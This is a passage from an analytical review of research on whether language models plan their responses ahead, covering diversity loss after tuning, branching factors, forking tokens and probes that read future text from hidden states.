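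Comparing answers to different prompts would separate stock formulas from passages specific to one question. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) used a similar control when it measured how much a model's reply reuses grammatical structures from the preceding turn of a conversation. The replies of instruction-tuned models overlapped more with the preceding turn than those of base models did. But they also overlapped more with an unrelated turn, and the difference between the two turns was smaller than for base models. Much of the apparent reuse came from structures that instruction-tuned models produce regardless of the preceding turn.

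### What the matched diversity, the order and the endings add

Li and colleagues answered some of these doubts by matching the models for variety, which shows that the chat model doesn't repeat long passages merely because it uses fewer different short phrases. The models may still have been writing different kinds of text, because a base model may continue a question as a forum thread, a list of further questions or a web page.

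In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) measured the share of word stems that two answers to the same question had in common, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat. On open-ended questions, the average was 0.11 for the base model and 0.34 for the chat model. A prompt with instructions and three sample exchanges raised the base model's average to 0.24 without any training, closing more than half of the gap. On controversial questions, the same prompt closed about a third of the gap.

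*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) found that base models are similarly sensitive to how the prompt ends when they have to state a decision. They put about 90 per cent of their probability on decision tokens if the prompt ended in a structured pattern, but less than 10 per cent if it ended in unstructured text. The prompt therefore probably explains part of the difference between the two Sankey diagrams for CRISPR.

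Lake and colleagues then gave the base model similar questions, the chat model's answers to them, and a summary of the chat model's answer to the question being asked. The closest of five base-model answers was now about as similar to the chat model's answer (0.33) as the chat model's answers were to one another (0.34). This suggests that tuning favoured an outline the base model could already produce. It doesn't show that the base model would choose the same outline, since the prompt included a summary of the answer.

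The fixed order of the spans is less independent evidence than it seems, because an alignment can't rearrange a text, so the spans it places in successive columns always come in the same order. The diagrams still show that the order is stable, because if the answers had contained the same passages in a shuffled order, few of them would have reached a high count in any one column. But the text so far could produce a stable order by itself. If a paragraph on syntax nearly always leads to one on performance, the model need not have represented performance any earlier.

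Llama 2 Chat's answers to the same prompt return to the same passage after stretches of different wording. This doesn't happen in the toy model with two essays, where answers that differ at the first word never converge again. The later passages in Llama 2 Chat's answers must therefore depend more on the prompt than on the exact words before them. The network could still be improvising, since it can draw on the prompt at every position.

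The high overlap at the start and end of the answers also has ordinary explanations. All answers start from the same prompt, and sampling has had little chance to separate them early on. Many may also close with a similar summary. For both kinds of model, the overlap curves are higher than they would be for the full texts, because the researchers removed every position in the alignment that fewer than five answers shared.

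The study therefore gives good evidence for the weakest claim, that someone who has seen other answers from Llama 2 Chat to a prompt can predict much of the next one, including the order of its topics. The evidence that the model represents later passages in advance is weak, because text that is easy to predict could also explain the probe results. There is no evidence that the passages shape the text between them, because the researchers didn't run any interventions.

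A simple intervention would be to replace an anchor span in the middle of an answer with different wording and let the model continue. The rest of the answer should become less coherent or less predictable if the span is scaffolding, but go on much as before if it is a habit. Li and colleagues say that fully characterising the blueprints will take dedicated work.

### Predicting text and acting

Li and colleagues also argue for a broader trade-off, which gives their paper its title. They call a base model a *world model* because it predicts arbitrary text, and a tuned model an *agent model* because it produces text to achieve a goal. They argue that an agent model has to keep its own future text predictable, while a world model has to preserve all the uncertainty of real documents. Because a model's capacity is limited, they expect that getting better at acting makes it worse at prediction,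 and vice versa.

Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, two tuned versions of Llama 2, had consistently higher perplexity than Llama 2 itself on nine collections of text, even on instructions and chat transcripts. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p(token), so a lower value means better prediction. Tuning also raised the perplexity of OLMo, another open model. After all the models were trained further on each collection, the tuned ones still had higher perplexity than their base models.

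Overconfidence can give a model high perplexity even if it ranks the possible words correctly, so Li and colleagues also counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one at the end of a narrative passage. After tuning, the average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the smaller model and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the larger. The share of exact matches fell from 68 to 57 per cent for the smaller model and from 68 to 66 per cent for the larger.

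Tuning clearly made these models worse at prediction, but that doesn't show that acting requires worse prediction. Probabilities must sum to one, so a model that is more confident in one answer to a question must give less probability to other answers to that question. This needn't affect its predictions for an encyclopaedia article, which gives it a different context. Measured by the number of plausible tokens, the tuned models' predictions on human text were no more concentrated than the base models', which makes it harder to blame the blueprints for the worse predictions there. The retraining result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the tuned models had to catch up with base models that started ahead and were also trained further.

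Later comparisons are mixed. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compared six base models with their chat versions on specialist text and found that the base models were generally better. The decline was especially large for Llama 2 7B, so Li and colleagues may have picked a model that shows the effect unusually strongly. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested knowledge of real-world statistical distributions and found that instruction-tuned models mostly matched or beat their base models. A model can evidently lose some of its ability to predict documents without becoming worse at answering questions about the world.

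Reinforcement learning can even improve a model's predictions when it trains the model to predict. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), it raised a model's accuracy at predicting a computer environment's responses from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent, and the training also made the model better at carrying out tasks. *From Word to World* (2026) reports that checking actions with a separate text-based world model improved GPT-4o's results on a simulated shopping task by 5.5 per cent. This fits Li and colleagues' suggestion of combining a predictor with an agent.

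In both cases, "world model" means a predictor of the consequences of actions, not of arbitrary text, so neither result contradicts the perplexity measurements. But both count against a general rule that getting better at acting must make a model worse at predicting. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that tuning makes models less able to be unpredictable, but it leaves open whether this loss is an unavoidable result of gaining the skills that tuning adds.

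### Repetition in newer models

Evidence that tuned models repeat themselves now extends well beyond Llama 2. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) found that a tuned model's text varied less in wording and meaning than its base model's. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) drew 50 answers to each open-ended question from each of 25 models and found passages repeated word for word across answers from the same model. Such passages also recurred when the researchers paraphrased the question, so the repetition can't depend entirely on the question's exact wording.

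In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that resembles the Sankey diagrams and merges many answers to one prompt into a graph, in which each answer is a path. When they asked a model for a short biography of an invented historical figure, most of the figures were called Elara and most of the biographies followed the same sentence template. In their user studies, the graph helped people judge more accurately which of two sets of answers was more diverse, but people found specific differences more accurately in a plain list. A Sankey diagram probably has the same weakness, because it makes the shared passages easy to see but hides the text between them.

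Li and colleagues compared models only before and after all of their tuning, which includes instruction tuning as well as RLHF. Newer studies measure each stage. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) gave a base model several answers to a prompt and measured how improbable the last one was under that model, given the earlier ones. They multiplied this by a coherence score so that random text wouldn't count as diverse. For OLMo 2 7B, diversity fell after instruction tuning, again after training on pairs of better and worse responses, and again after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. However, they cut every answer off at 100 tokens, so the result applies only to openings, and the base model again received its prompts without a chat format.

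In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked versions of Olmo 3, a later model in the same series, on 15 tasks. One version was trained on reasoning texts that two other models had written. Its diversity of meaning fell 62 per cent below the base model's after instruction tuning alone and changed little in the later stages. A version with more varied training data was 38 per cent below the base model after instruction tuning, and training on response pairs lowered it by another 23 points. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model preserved 93 per cent of its diversity.

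The argument about noisy starts concerns reinforcement learning, so it can't be the main explanation for the narrowing in Olmo 3, which came mostly from imitating a narrow set of examples. Some of the narrowing was simply the removal of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, about 60 per cent of the narrowing remained on mathematics problems, but less than 10 per cent remained on one set of programming tasks.

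The repetition also took a different form in Olmo 3, where the answers became more alike in meaning while their vocabulary and phrasing stayed as varied as before or became more so. In story writing, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A search for shared passages of 30 characters would miss much of this similarity. The same content in varied wording suggests an outline more than verbatim repetition does, but a model could also produce it by learning one good answer and rewording it each time.

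## How early a response becomes fixed

Repeated passages show that a tuned model's answers to a prompt resemble one another, but not how early each answer becomes fixed. Researchers have studied this by measuring how many next tokens remain plausible at each point in a response, and by sampling many endings to a partial response to see how much they differ. These methods don't examine hidden states, so they can't show a plan directly, but their results limit what a plan could look like.

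### Counting the plausible next tokens

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use a measure called the *branching factor*, the effective number of plausible next tokens. It comes from the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

H = −Σ p · log p

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The branching factor at that point is exp(H). If four tokens each have probability 0.25, H is 1.39 and the branching factor is 4. If one token has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, H is 0.17 and the branching factor is 1.18.

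For a response of N tokens, the researchers calculate the branching factor by dividing the total entropy by N and then taking the exponential. A tree that splits B ways at each of N steps has Bᴺ endings, so even a low branching factor allows many different texts. A branching factor of 1.2 over 100 tokens corresponds to about 80 million.

Yang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks ranging from multiple-choice questions to stories, and measured the branching factor over every five tokens. It was typically two to five times higher in the base models than in the tuned models. The gap was largest at the start of a response, where it could reach 12 for a base model against 1.2 for a tuned one. These figures are for text sampled at p = 0.9, so a token with probability 0.97 counts as certain.

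Instruction tuning can produce most of this gap, just as it produced most of the narrowing in Olmo 3. In one openly released series of models, the branching factor for story writing fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after instruction tuning, and then only to 2.17 after either of two methods of preference training. OLMo 2 7B showed the same pattern, but in OLMo 2 13B preference training had the larger effect.

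The size of the gap also depends on the task and the sampling rule. On science and mathematics questions with stricter sampling, the branching factor was 1.31 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model and 1.28 for its tuned version. Yet looser sampling cut the base model's accuracy from 78.0 to 63.5 per cent and the tuned model's only from 78.5 to 75.9 per cent. The models evidently differed in ways that the average branching factor under stricter sampling didn't capture.

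### Why responses narrow as they go

The branching factor usually fell as the response got longer, in both base and tuned models. Yang and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the model "may have a certain generation plan to follow". But the branching factor also fell when the prompt was a string of random tokens, which gave the model nothing to plan.

To find out why the branching factor declines over a response, researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens with random ones and let the model continue. In both kinds of model, the branching factor jumped and then generally declined again. Text seems to become more predictable because the model has more of its own text to go on, so the decline isn't evidence of a plan.

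New information can widen the range of likely continuations again. The researchers gave models a task, a partial plan and a message about what had just happened. In one scenario, a robot is carrying a fragile package through a corridor, and the message reports either normal progress or a cart blocking the way. Bad news raised the branching factor, as expected if the model had to replace its plan. However, replacing the message with random characters also raised it, so the increase may only reflect unexpected input.

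### Giving a base model the opening words

The gap between base and tuned models is largest at the start of a response. Yang and colleagues tested what a base model does when it receives a tuned model's opening words, using a method from *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024). The base model writes the response, but a small tuned model supplies the next word whenever the probability of the base model's top token falls below a threshold.

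In an example from Fei and colleagues, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 of them make it, and the question is how many do not. The base model, Llama-2-70b, immediately gives the wrong answer, 21. When the small model supplies the words "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the base model works through the problem and reaches 17.

Yang and colleagues used Llama-3-70B as the base model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the helper. Most of the words the helper inserted came early in the response, and the branching factor dropped quickly on general requests and more slowly on multiple-choice questions. They conclude that tuning steers a model towards stylistic words such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations already present in the base model.

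Accuracy results support this view. When asked to join the last letters of several names, Fei and colleagues' base model with 27 billion parameters scored 6.7 per cent, and a tuned model with 2 billion scored 4.7 per cent. Together they scored 86.0 per cent, more than the tuned version of the large model (82.0). The small model can hardly have supplied the ability, so most of it must have come from the base model. On school mathematics problems, however, the pair scored 74.6 per cent, below the large tuned model's 85.4.

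The test covers more than opening words, because the helper can intervene wherever the base model is uncertain. In Fei and colleagues' experiments, it affected about 10 per cent of the tokens. The base model would have branched at these points, so some of the drop in branching factor follows from the test's design. A cleaner test would supply only the first few words and then compare the base model's text with the tuned model's.

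Whether tuning adds routes or selects existing ones is also partly a matter of degree. Under the formula for the best policy, tuning only rescales the base model's probabilities, but a route that goes from one chance in a billion to one in two is new for practical purposes. The nudging results suggest that many of the tuned model's routes are much easier to reach from the base model than a one-in-a-billion route, since a few ordinary words are enough. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) gives similar evidence for tasks that call for a random choice. It reports that what it calls seeds in a base model predict which answers tuned models collapse onto, even in a different model family.

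### A plan or a habit

A response's opening may be predictable because the model has worked out from the prompt how it will answer, or because it has learned to begin most answers in the same way. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, provide evidence for the second explanation. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.65, and its 20th most probable about 0.00001. When the researchers fixed the first token and let the model continue normally, it solved 87.7 per cent of the problems starting with the most probable token and 85.4 per cent starting with the 20th.

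The tuned version of Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one first token, although its accuracy hardly depended on which token came first. The base version had a milder preference, but its accuracy did fall with less likely openings. A greater need for the right opening therefore can't explain the tuned version's stronger preference.

The first token still affected what followed. Responses that began with the 20th choice of first token were more varied in meaning than ordinary ones, even with that token removed from the comparison. If the model had already formed a complete plan from the prompt, changing the first token should have left the rest much the same. But a score for variety of meaning can't distinguish a different method from a different explanation of the same method.

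### Swapping one token and sampling the endings

Entropy measures how many tokens are plausible, regardless of whether the choice between them affects the result. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which can both be likely even when either leads to the same result. Yang and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a token with a probability of only 0.01 leads to a very different continuation. To find the choices that matter, researchers have to complete the response from each candidate token and compare the results.

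*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered a problem about selling a book. A price of 27.50 gives a 10 per cent profit, and the model had to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. It correctly worked out that the book had cost 25.00, so the correct answer was a 3 per cent profit. But it then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss" and concluded that there was a 3 per cent loss. The paper found that the word "loss" shifted the probable final answers sharply away from the correct one.

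The method they used comes from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, which calls such words *forking tokens*. It has four steps:

1. The model writes one answer by greedy decoding.
2. At each position, the researchers try every likely token, meaning those among the top ten with a probability of at least 5 per cent, and sample 30 continuations from each.
3. A second model reads off the final answer of each continuation. The shares of the different answers, weighted by probability, form the *outcome distribution* at that position.
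4. A statistical model looks for *change points*, where the outcome distribution shifts abruptly.

A single answer takes about a million tokens to analyse, so the study covered only 30 questions for each of seven tasks. It counted an answer as having a change point if the evidence favoured at least one change over none by more than nine to one. The results for GPT-3.5 were:

| Task | Answers with a change point |
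|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics problems | 30% |
| School mathematics problems | 27% |
| Short stories | 7% |
| Keeping track of coin flips | 0% |

Each story prompt supplied two possible endings and required the model to use one, so the test could detect only a change between them. The low figure for stories therefore doesn't mean the model planned them more firmly.

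### Which tokens change the outcome

Some forking tokens state a fact that the answer depends on. One question asked the model for an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia", after which the probability concentrated on Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Other forking tokens look trivial. In a problem about energy use, the probable answer depended on whether the model next wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". In two further cases from *The Direction of Ignorance*, the answers diverged at a full stop and at the word "The".

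*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of its forking points in competition mathematics fell within or right after a key reasoning step. But it selected these points by the model's confidence, not by whether the final answer changed, so they may include many choices of the "company" kind.

As with the two essays about the city, responses will branch in some way whenever the prompt leaves the answer open. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time, every response starts with a 40 per cent chance of being right and ends at either 0 or 100 per cent. The experiments can show whether most of that change happens at a few tokens or is spread over many.

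Thirty samples are too few to reliably distinguish a real change between neighbouring positions from chance. If half the continuations lead to a certain answer, an estimate from 30 samples has a standard error of 9 percentage points. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* also weighted each continuation by its own probability, although sampling already favours likely continuations, so a few of them could dominate the estimate. The paper claims that a sampled answer has only a 13 to 33 per cent chance, depending on the task, of containing no token that would greatly change the outcome. Noise in the estimates would make this chance look smaller than it is.

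Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, repeated the analysis with 200 continuations for each likely token in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions. They also tested a reasoning model of the same size, resampling it only between sentences. Much of the earlier jitter disappeared. The outcome distribution stayed steady or drifted slowly for long stretches and jumped sharply at a few points. The researchers tested large jumps in 35 questions where at least 15 per cent of the probability moved between answers at a single step, and in 21 where at least 20 per cent did. In the remaining questions, the answer was presumably either almost certain from the start or settled gradually.

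These results are more reliable than the earlier ones, but they cover only short answers from two small models. According to the paper, an AI agent carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

### Does a model commit itself early?

Yang and colleagues used a simpler resampling method and drew a stronger conclusion. They cut off a reasoning model's answers at the 25th or 200th token, sampled new endings and found that accuracy dropped, especially after the later cut. They infer that the model becomes committed to one path, so departing from it late leads to errors.

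This inference is doubtful. By the chain rule, if a model samples an opening and the same model later continues it, the full response has exactly the same distribution as an uninterrupted one, so average accuracy should be the same wherever the cut falls. Commitment alone can't cause a drop, but one could arise if the experiment favoured certain openings, changed the sampling settings or combined several endings in a vote.

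*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* suggests that unexpected forks may mean a model's answer is settled as it writes. A person who accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to fit, but a language model might. Some forks come very late. In answering a physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote out a formula whose value was 8.9, the correct answer. When stating the result, it gave a probability of 54 per cent to "9", which led to the wrong answer 9.8, and 29 per cent to "8".

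A late fork like this is evidence against a single plan, made from the prompt, that already includes the final answer. A model could still plan its method, such as identifying the actress first and her film second, and keep to that order whichever name it wrote. It could also have started with a plan for one answer and formed a new plan after sampling an unlikely token. Some decisions may be settled much earlier than these answers. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that, before a model began reasoning, probes could predict with over 90 per cent accuracy whether it would use an external tool.

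Distinguishing a revised plan from improvisation requires looking inside the model, as Zur and colleagues have begun to do. For the book problem, they steered the model towards the correct answer from different points in its response. Steering early in the response made that answer more likely, but steering after the model had written "loss" had almost no effect. We would expect this result if the model had committed to a plan at that word, but also if it simply reads "loss" in its own text and continues consistently.

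They also trained probes to predict the outcome distribution from hidden states. A probe on Llama's own hidden states had an error of 0.11, compared with 0.19 for a probe on the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B, a different model given the same text. This suggests that Llama's hidden states contain information about its probable answer that isn't obvious from the text. However, the comparison used only ten questions. Llama is also the larger model, so it may simply represent the text in more detail.

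## Reading a response from hidden states before it is written

Zur and colleagues read a model's probable answer from its hidden states partway through a response. Other researchers have trained probes on earlier states, some from before the response begins.

Early work looked only a few tokens ahead. *Future Lens* (Pal et al., 2023) showed that the hidden state at a single position can predict, to some extent, tokens beyond the next one, but did not call this planning. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tested whether networks learn to prepare such information or whether it is a by-product of predicting the next token.

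### Preparing for later tokens or leaving traces

Wu and colleagues call the learned preparation pre-caching and the useful by-products breadcrumbs. An example of a breadcrumb is the subject of a sentence, which helps a network predict the next word and often later words too.

Wu and colleagues compare ordinary models with *myopic* ones, in which later positions can still read earlier hidden states but send no learning signal back to them. If a myopic model predicts about as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance. They call the difference between the two models' *loss* (a measure of prediction error) the *myopia gap*.

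They began with an artificial task on which pre-caching should help a great deal. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and the result zₙ of a weighted coin toss, and it must output

yₙ = xₙ if zₙ = 0
yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if zₙ = 1

The model doesn't need sin(10xₙ) at position n, but computing it there means it later only has to add ten stored values instead of computing ten sines at once. A two-layer network learned to do this through ordinary training. Linear probes found sin(10xₙ) in the hidden state after the first layer. The probes couldn't have computed the sine themselves, because it has almost no linear relation to the input.

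The network pre-cached sines even when the coin flip selected the sum at only 1 per cent of positions, so each sine had about a 90 per cent chance of never being needed. Its loss, scaled for how rarely the sum came up, was 0.096. The myopic network's loss was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero.

The results for ordinary text were very different. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. The researchers also trained a model that only had to predict the next token, because a frozen copy of the ordinary model supplied the earlier hidden states. This lowered the loss only from 3.28 to 3.26. The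 ordinary model therefore loses very little next-token accuracy by preparing for later tokens.

Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models carry forward in natural language. Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. In the Pythia family, the myopia gap grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, though these models had ordinary pretraining before the myopic training began. The passages were again 64 tokens long, too short to reveal any preparation for later paragraphs.

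Neither pre-caching nor breadcrumbs is the same as planning. The stored sines are pre-cached, but they are terms in a later sum and don't represent a goal that the outputs in between lead up to. The components for "accountant" that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3 meet the strict definition of a plan, but they would count as breadcrumbs because they help the model choose "an" as the next token.

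### Six properties of a response

The broadest claim that models represent whole responses in advance comes from Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. They say that a model shows *response planning* if a probe on the hidden states of the prompt can predict a property of the whole response. They tested six properties:

| Property | The model's task | What the probe predicts | Result of guessing |
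|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer a general request | Number of tokens | No correlation |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a mathematics problem in numbered steps | Number of steps, up to eight | No correlation |
| Story choice | Continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal | Which of four animals | 25% correct |
| Final answer | Explain briefly, then choose an option | Which of five options | 20% correct |
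| Confidence | Analyse a hard multiple-choice question, then answer | Whether the answer is correct | 50% correct |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a statement, then support it or express doubt | Whether the verdict fits the facts | 50% correct |

The models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, each in a base and a tuned version. They generated all responses with greedy decoding, so random sampling did not limit prediction accuracy. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer. For each property, the researchers searched for the best model layer and probe size, then tested the probe on held-out prompts.

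The probes predicted all six properties better than guessing, in both base and tuned models. They also worked, though less well, on a different dataset for the same task, such as a new set of mathematics problems. Making the probes' hidden layer larger than 128 units brought no improvement. Length and number of steps were easiest to read in the middle layers, and the animal and the final answer in later layers. The remaining two properties were about equally easy to read in every layer after the first few.

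Dong and colleagues also compared tuned models of different sizes, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each of four model families, larger models gave better predictions of length and story choice, but a larger model from one family didn't necessarily do better than a smaller one from another. Larger models also tend to have hidden states with more dimensions, which give a probe more features to use, so the trend may not be entirely due to better planning.

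Predictions of response length and number of steps were close to the true values in the tuned models but correlated with them more weakly in the base models. Predictions of the other four properties were good in both kinds of model. Dong and colleagues infer that pretraining already teaches models to plan content and behaviour, while planning structure requires further training.

However, each probe predicted its own model's responses, and the tuned models received a plain instruction, while the base models received worked examples and had to write a marker when they finished. The tuned models' answers may simply have more regular lengths, which would make them easier to predict. As in Li and colleagues' probing experiment, both the hidden states and the text differ between the models, so the comparison can't show that tuned models look further ahead.

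The researchers also asked models to estimate the length of their answers before writing them. Base models' estimates barely correlated with the actual lengths, and most tuned models did only slightly better, still far worse than the probes. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that the models have plans they can't report. But the models may also be bad at counting tokens, and the actual lengths came from separate answers, written without an estimate first.

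### What the probes may be reading

Guessing is a weak baseline when the prompts differ a lot. Suppose half the prompts ask for a haiku, which always takes 20 tokens, and the other half ask for an essay, which takes 600 tokens on average with a standard deviation of 100. If a probe only distinguished the two requests, its predictions would have a correlation of 0.97 with the actual lengths, but it couldn't tell a short essay from a long one. A better baseline would be a probe on the hidden states of a different model given the same prompts, the control Zur and colleagues used.

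Dong and colleagues argue against such a simple explanation because the properties become readable only as the network processes the prompt. But understanding a prompt also takes processing. The hidden state at the end of a mathematics problem may represent how complicated the problem is, and complicated problems need more steps. Similarly, a probe could predict whether an answer will be correct by detecting how hard the question is. It would be strange to call this a plan, since the model isn't aiming to get the answer wrong.

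The final answer is a better candidate for a plan. One question asks where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were, and one option is "populated areas". A model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write an explanation that leads up to it. This would be backward planning over a whole sentence, but Dong and colleagues didn't test whether the early answer affected the explanation.

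The scores may also overstate how much a probe can predict from the prompt alone, because some of the test data came from partway through responses. To get more examples, the researchers cut responses off shortly before the key information and took the hidden state at the cut. One response introduces "a chatty parrot", and a hidden state from just after "chatty" would contain far more clues than the prompt.

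The same procedure makes it harder to interpret how the signal changed while the model was writing. For story choice and confidence, the probes were accurate at the start of a response, less accurate in the middle and more accurate again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model begins with an overview, then concentrates on individual tokens, and finally has enough text to make the outcome clear. But if most of the probes' training examples came from the prompt or from just before the key information, the probes may have been trained on too few examples from the middle of responses. The model can also attend to the prompt throughout, so a weaker signal at one position doesn't mean that the model has lost the information.

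### Overwriting the end of the prompt

Hanna and Ameisen object to inferring a plan from a successful probe at all. Future text can be easy to decode even when no planning is needed, as in their examples of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and, simpler still, a model that always outputs the same token.

They then tested the objection on the story task. They took the opening sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked models to continue each with a sentence that introduced a new animal. Keeping only the four most common animals typically left more than 600 examples. For Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt had an F1 score between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first, similar to Dong and colleagues' result. F1 is close to accuracy when the classes are balanced. Because this probe used only the prompt, the success on animals can't be due to the extra examples from partway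 through responses. For Qwen-3 models, the scores ranged from below 0.5 to about 0.6.

Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether this information affected the story. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. At the last token of the first prompt, they replaced the hidden states in every layer with those from the second, then let the model write. If the state at that position determined the animal, the second prompt's animal should have appeared. In every model, this happened less than 10 per cent of the time. The animal changed at all in fewer than 30 per cent of cases, so most stories kept their original animal even though the state the probe had read was replaced. In most of their models, Ma and Rui similarly found that they could read a rhyme from hidden states more reliably than they could change it by overwriting those states.

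This shows that the state at the end of the prompt is usually neither necessary nor sufficient for the choice of animal. It doesn't rule out a plan stored at other positions in the prompt, which the model could still use. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several representations might contribute together, in which case one would have to change all of them. They also note that the replacement had more effect in Llama-3-8B, the only model that both studies tested, than in the Qwen-3 models.

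Their other reason for doubting that the models planned is the text itself. In one story, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage. Many animals are small and curious, so the words before "fox" don't suggest a fox in particular. Even if the model had represented the fox earlier, there would be no sign of backward planning.

The general objection applies to all six properties that Dong and colleagues study, because the evidence for each is that a probe can read it. The overwriting experiment covers only the choice of animal, where a plan would have been little use, so it leaves open whether an early representation of the final answer shapes the explanation that comes before that answer. Dong and colleagues describe the causal role of these representations as a primary challenge for future work.

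### Decoding the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to recover the text of a coming paragraph instead of a single property. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write a million texts, with about ten million paragraphs in all, and took the hidden states at the blank lines between paragraphs. They turned these states into text in two ways:

- **Continuation.** They copied the states into a second run of the same model, whose prompt was just a blank line, and let it write up to 128 tokens. This run had no access to the original text, so anything specific it wrote had to come from the copied states.
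- **Mapping.** They trained a linear map from the hidden states to a vector that summarises the next paragraph. An autoencoder, a network that compresses text into such vectors and restores it, then turned the predicted vector into words.

The scores measure how similar each output was to the real paragraph. A model that started from a blank line without any copied states scored 0.20. Continuation scored 0.43 and mapping 0.55. A model given the first five tokens of the real paragraph instead of hidden states scored 0.50, so the hidden states helped about as much as those five tokens. Writing the paragraph again from the full original context scored 0.82.

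The decoded paragraphs had the right subject more often than the right details. A language model judged 76 per cent of the mapped paragraphs to be at least on a related subject, compared with 43 per cent for continuation and 4 per cent for the blank line alone. But only 3 per cent of the mapped paragraphs and 15 per cent of the continuations shared details with some supporting facts, compared with 79 per cent of the paragraphs regenerated from the full context.

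Successive paragraphs of an essay usually share a subject, so a hidden state that encoded only that subject would easily outperform the blank-line baseline. Another paragraph from the same essay would have been a stronger baseline. The hidden state must also determine the probabilities for the first token of the new paragraph, which probably accounts for part of the five tokens' worth of information.

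To address the problem of shared subjects, Pochinkov and colleagues used texts that switched between unrelated topics, such as from blockchain to Mayan architecture. Using Gemma-2-9B, they applied continuation to each token near the switch. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model is fairly short-sighted and forms its plan for a paragraph only when it reaches it.

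The method could also have missed a plan that the model already had. If a hidden state comes from the middle of a sentence about blockchain, a model that continues from it will probably finish that sentence, even if the state also contains information about architecture. The result is therefore better evidence of what the model was about to write than of everything it represented.

The continuation method shows that the copied states can cause the model to write a paragraph on a given topic. In a related experiment, the researchers combined layers from two runs, one about to write about kidney disease and the other about monster trucks. Layers 25 to 35 of the model's 42 had the most influence on the topic. But the states had this effect in a run with no other information about what to write. When the model wrote the original text, it also had the request in its context, so overwriting the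 states might have had as little effect there as it did for the story animals. Pochinkov and colleagues leave open how much the signals they decode affect what the model writes.

They also looked for an outline of the whole text, which comes closest to a global plan. A larger model summarised each text in bullet points, and they used a linear map to predict that summary from the hidden state right after the prompt. The predicted summary matched the real one at least moderately in subject in 54 per cent of cases, but shared even minimal details in only 24 per cent. Even the match in subject is weak evidence of an outline, because each prompt gave a title and a vague list of topics to cover. Either this small model had no detailed outline, or the outline was spread over several positions or stored in a form that a linear map can't read.

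### How the horizon depends on the task

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied how far ahead a network's computations reach in different tasks. They trained small models with the same architecture as the smallest version of GPT-3, so their results concern what training can produce, not what chatbots do.

A probe can score well partly because of what it learns itself. To avoid this, they trained a second network to compress groups of hidden states into a limited set of codes, without telling it what to look for. They then counted how often the codes occurred together and calculated the *mutual information*,

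I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes a and b. It is zero if the two codes are independent, and it increases the more one reveals about the other. Here, A summarises what the network computed while reading the prompt, except in its last layer, and B summarises the final hidden state at a later position. The compression discards information, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare values only within an experiment.

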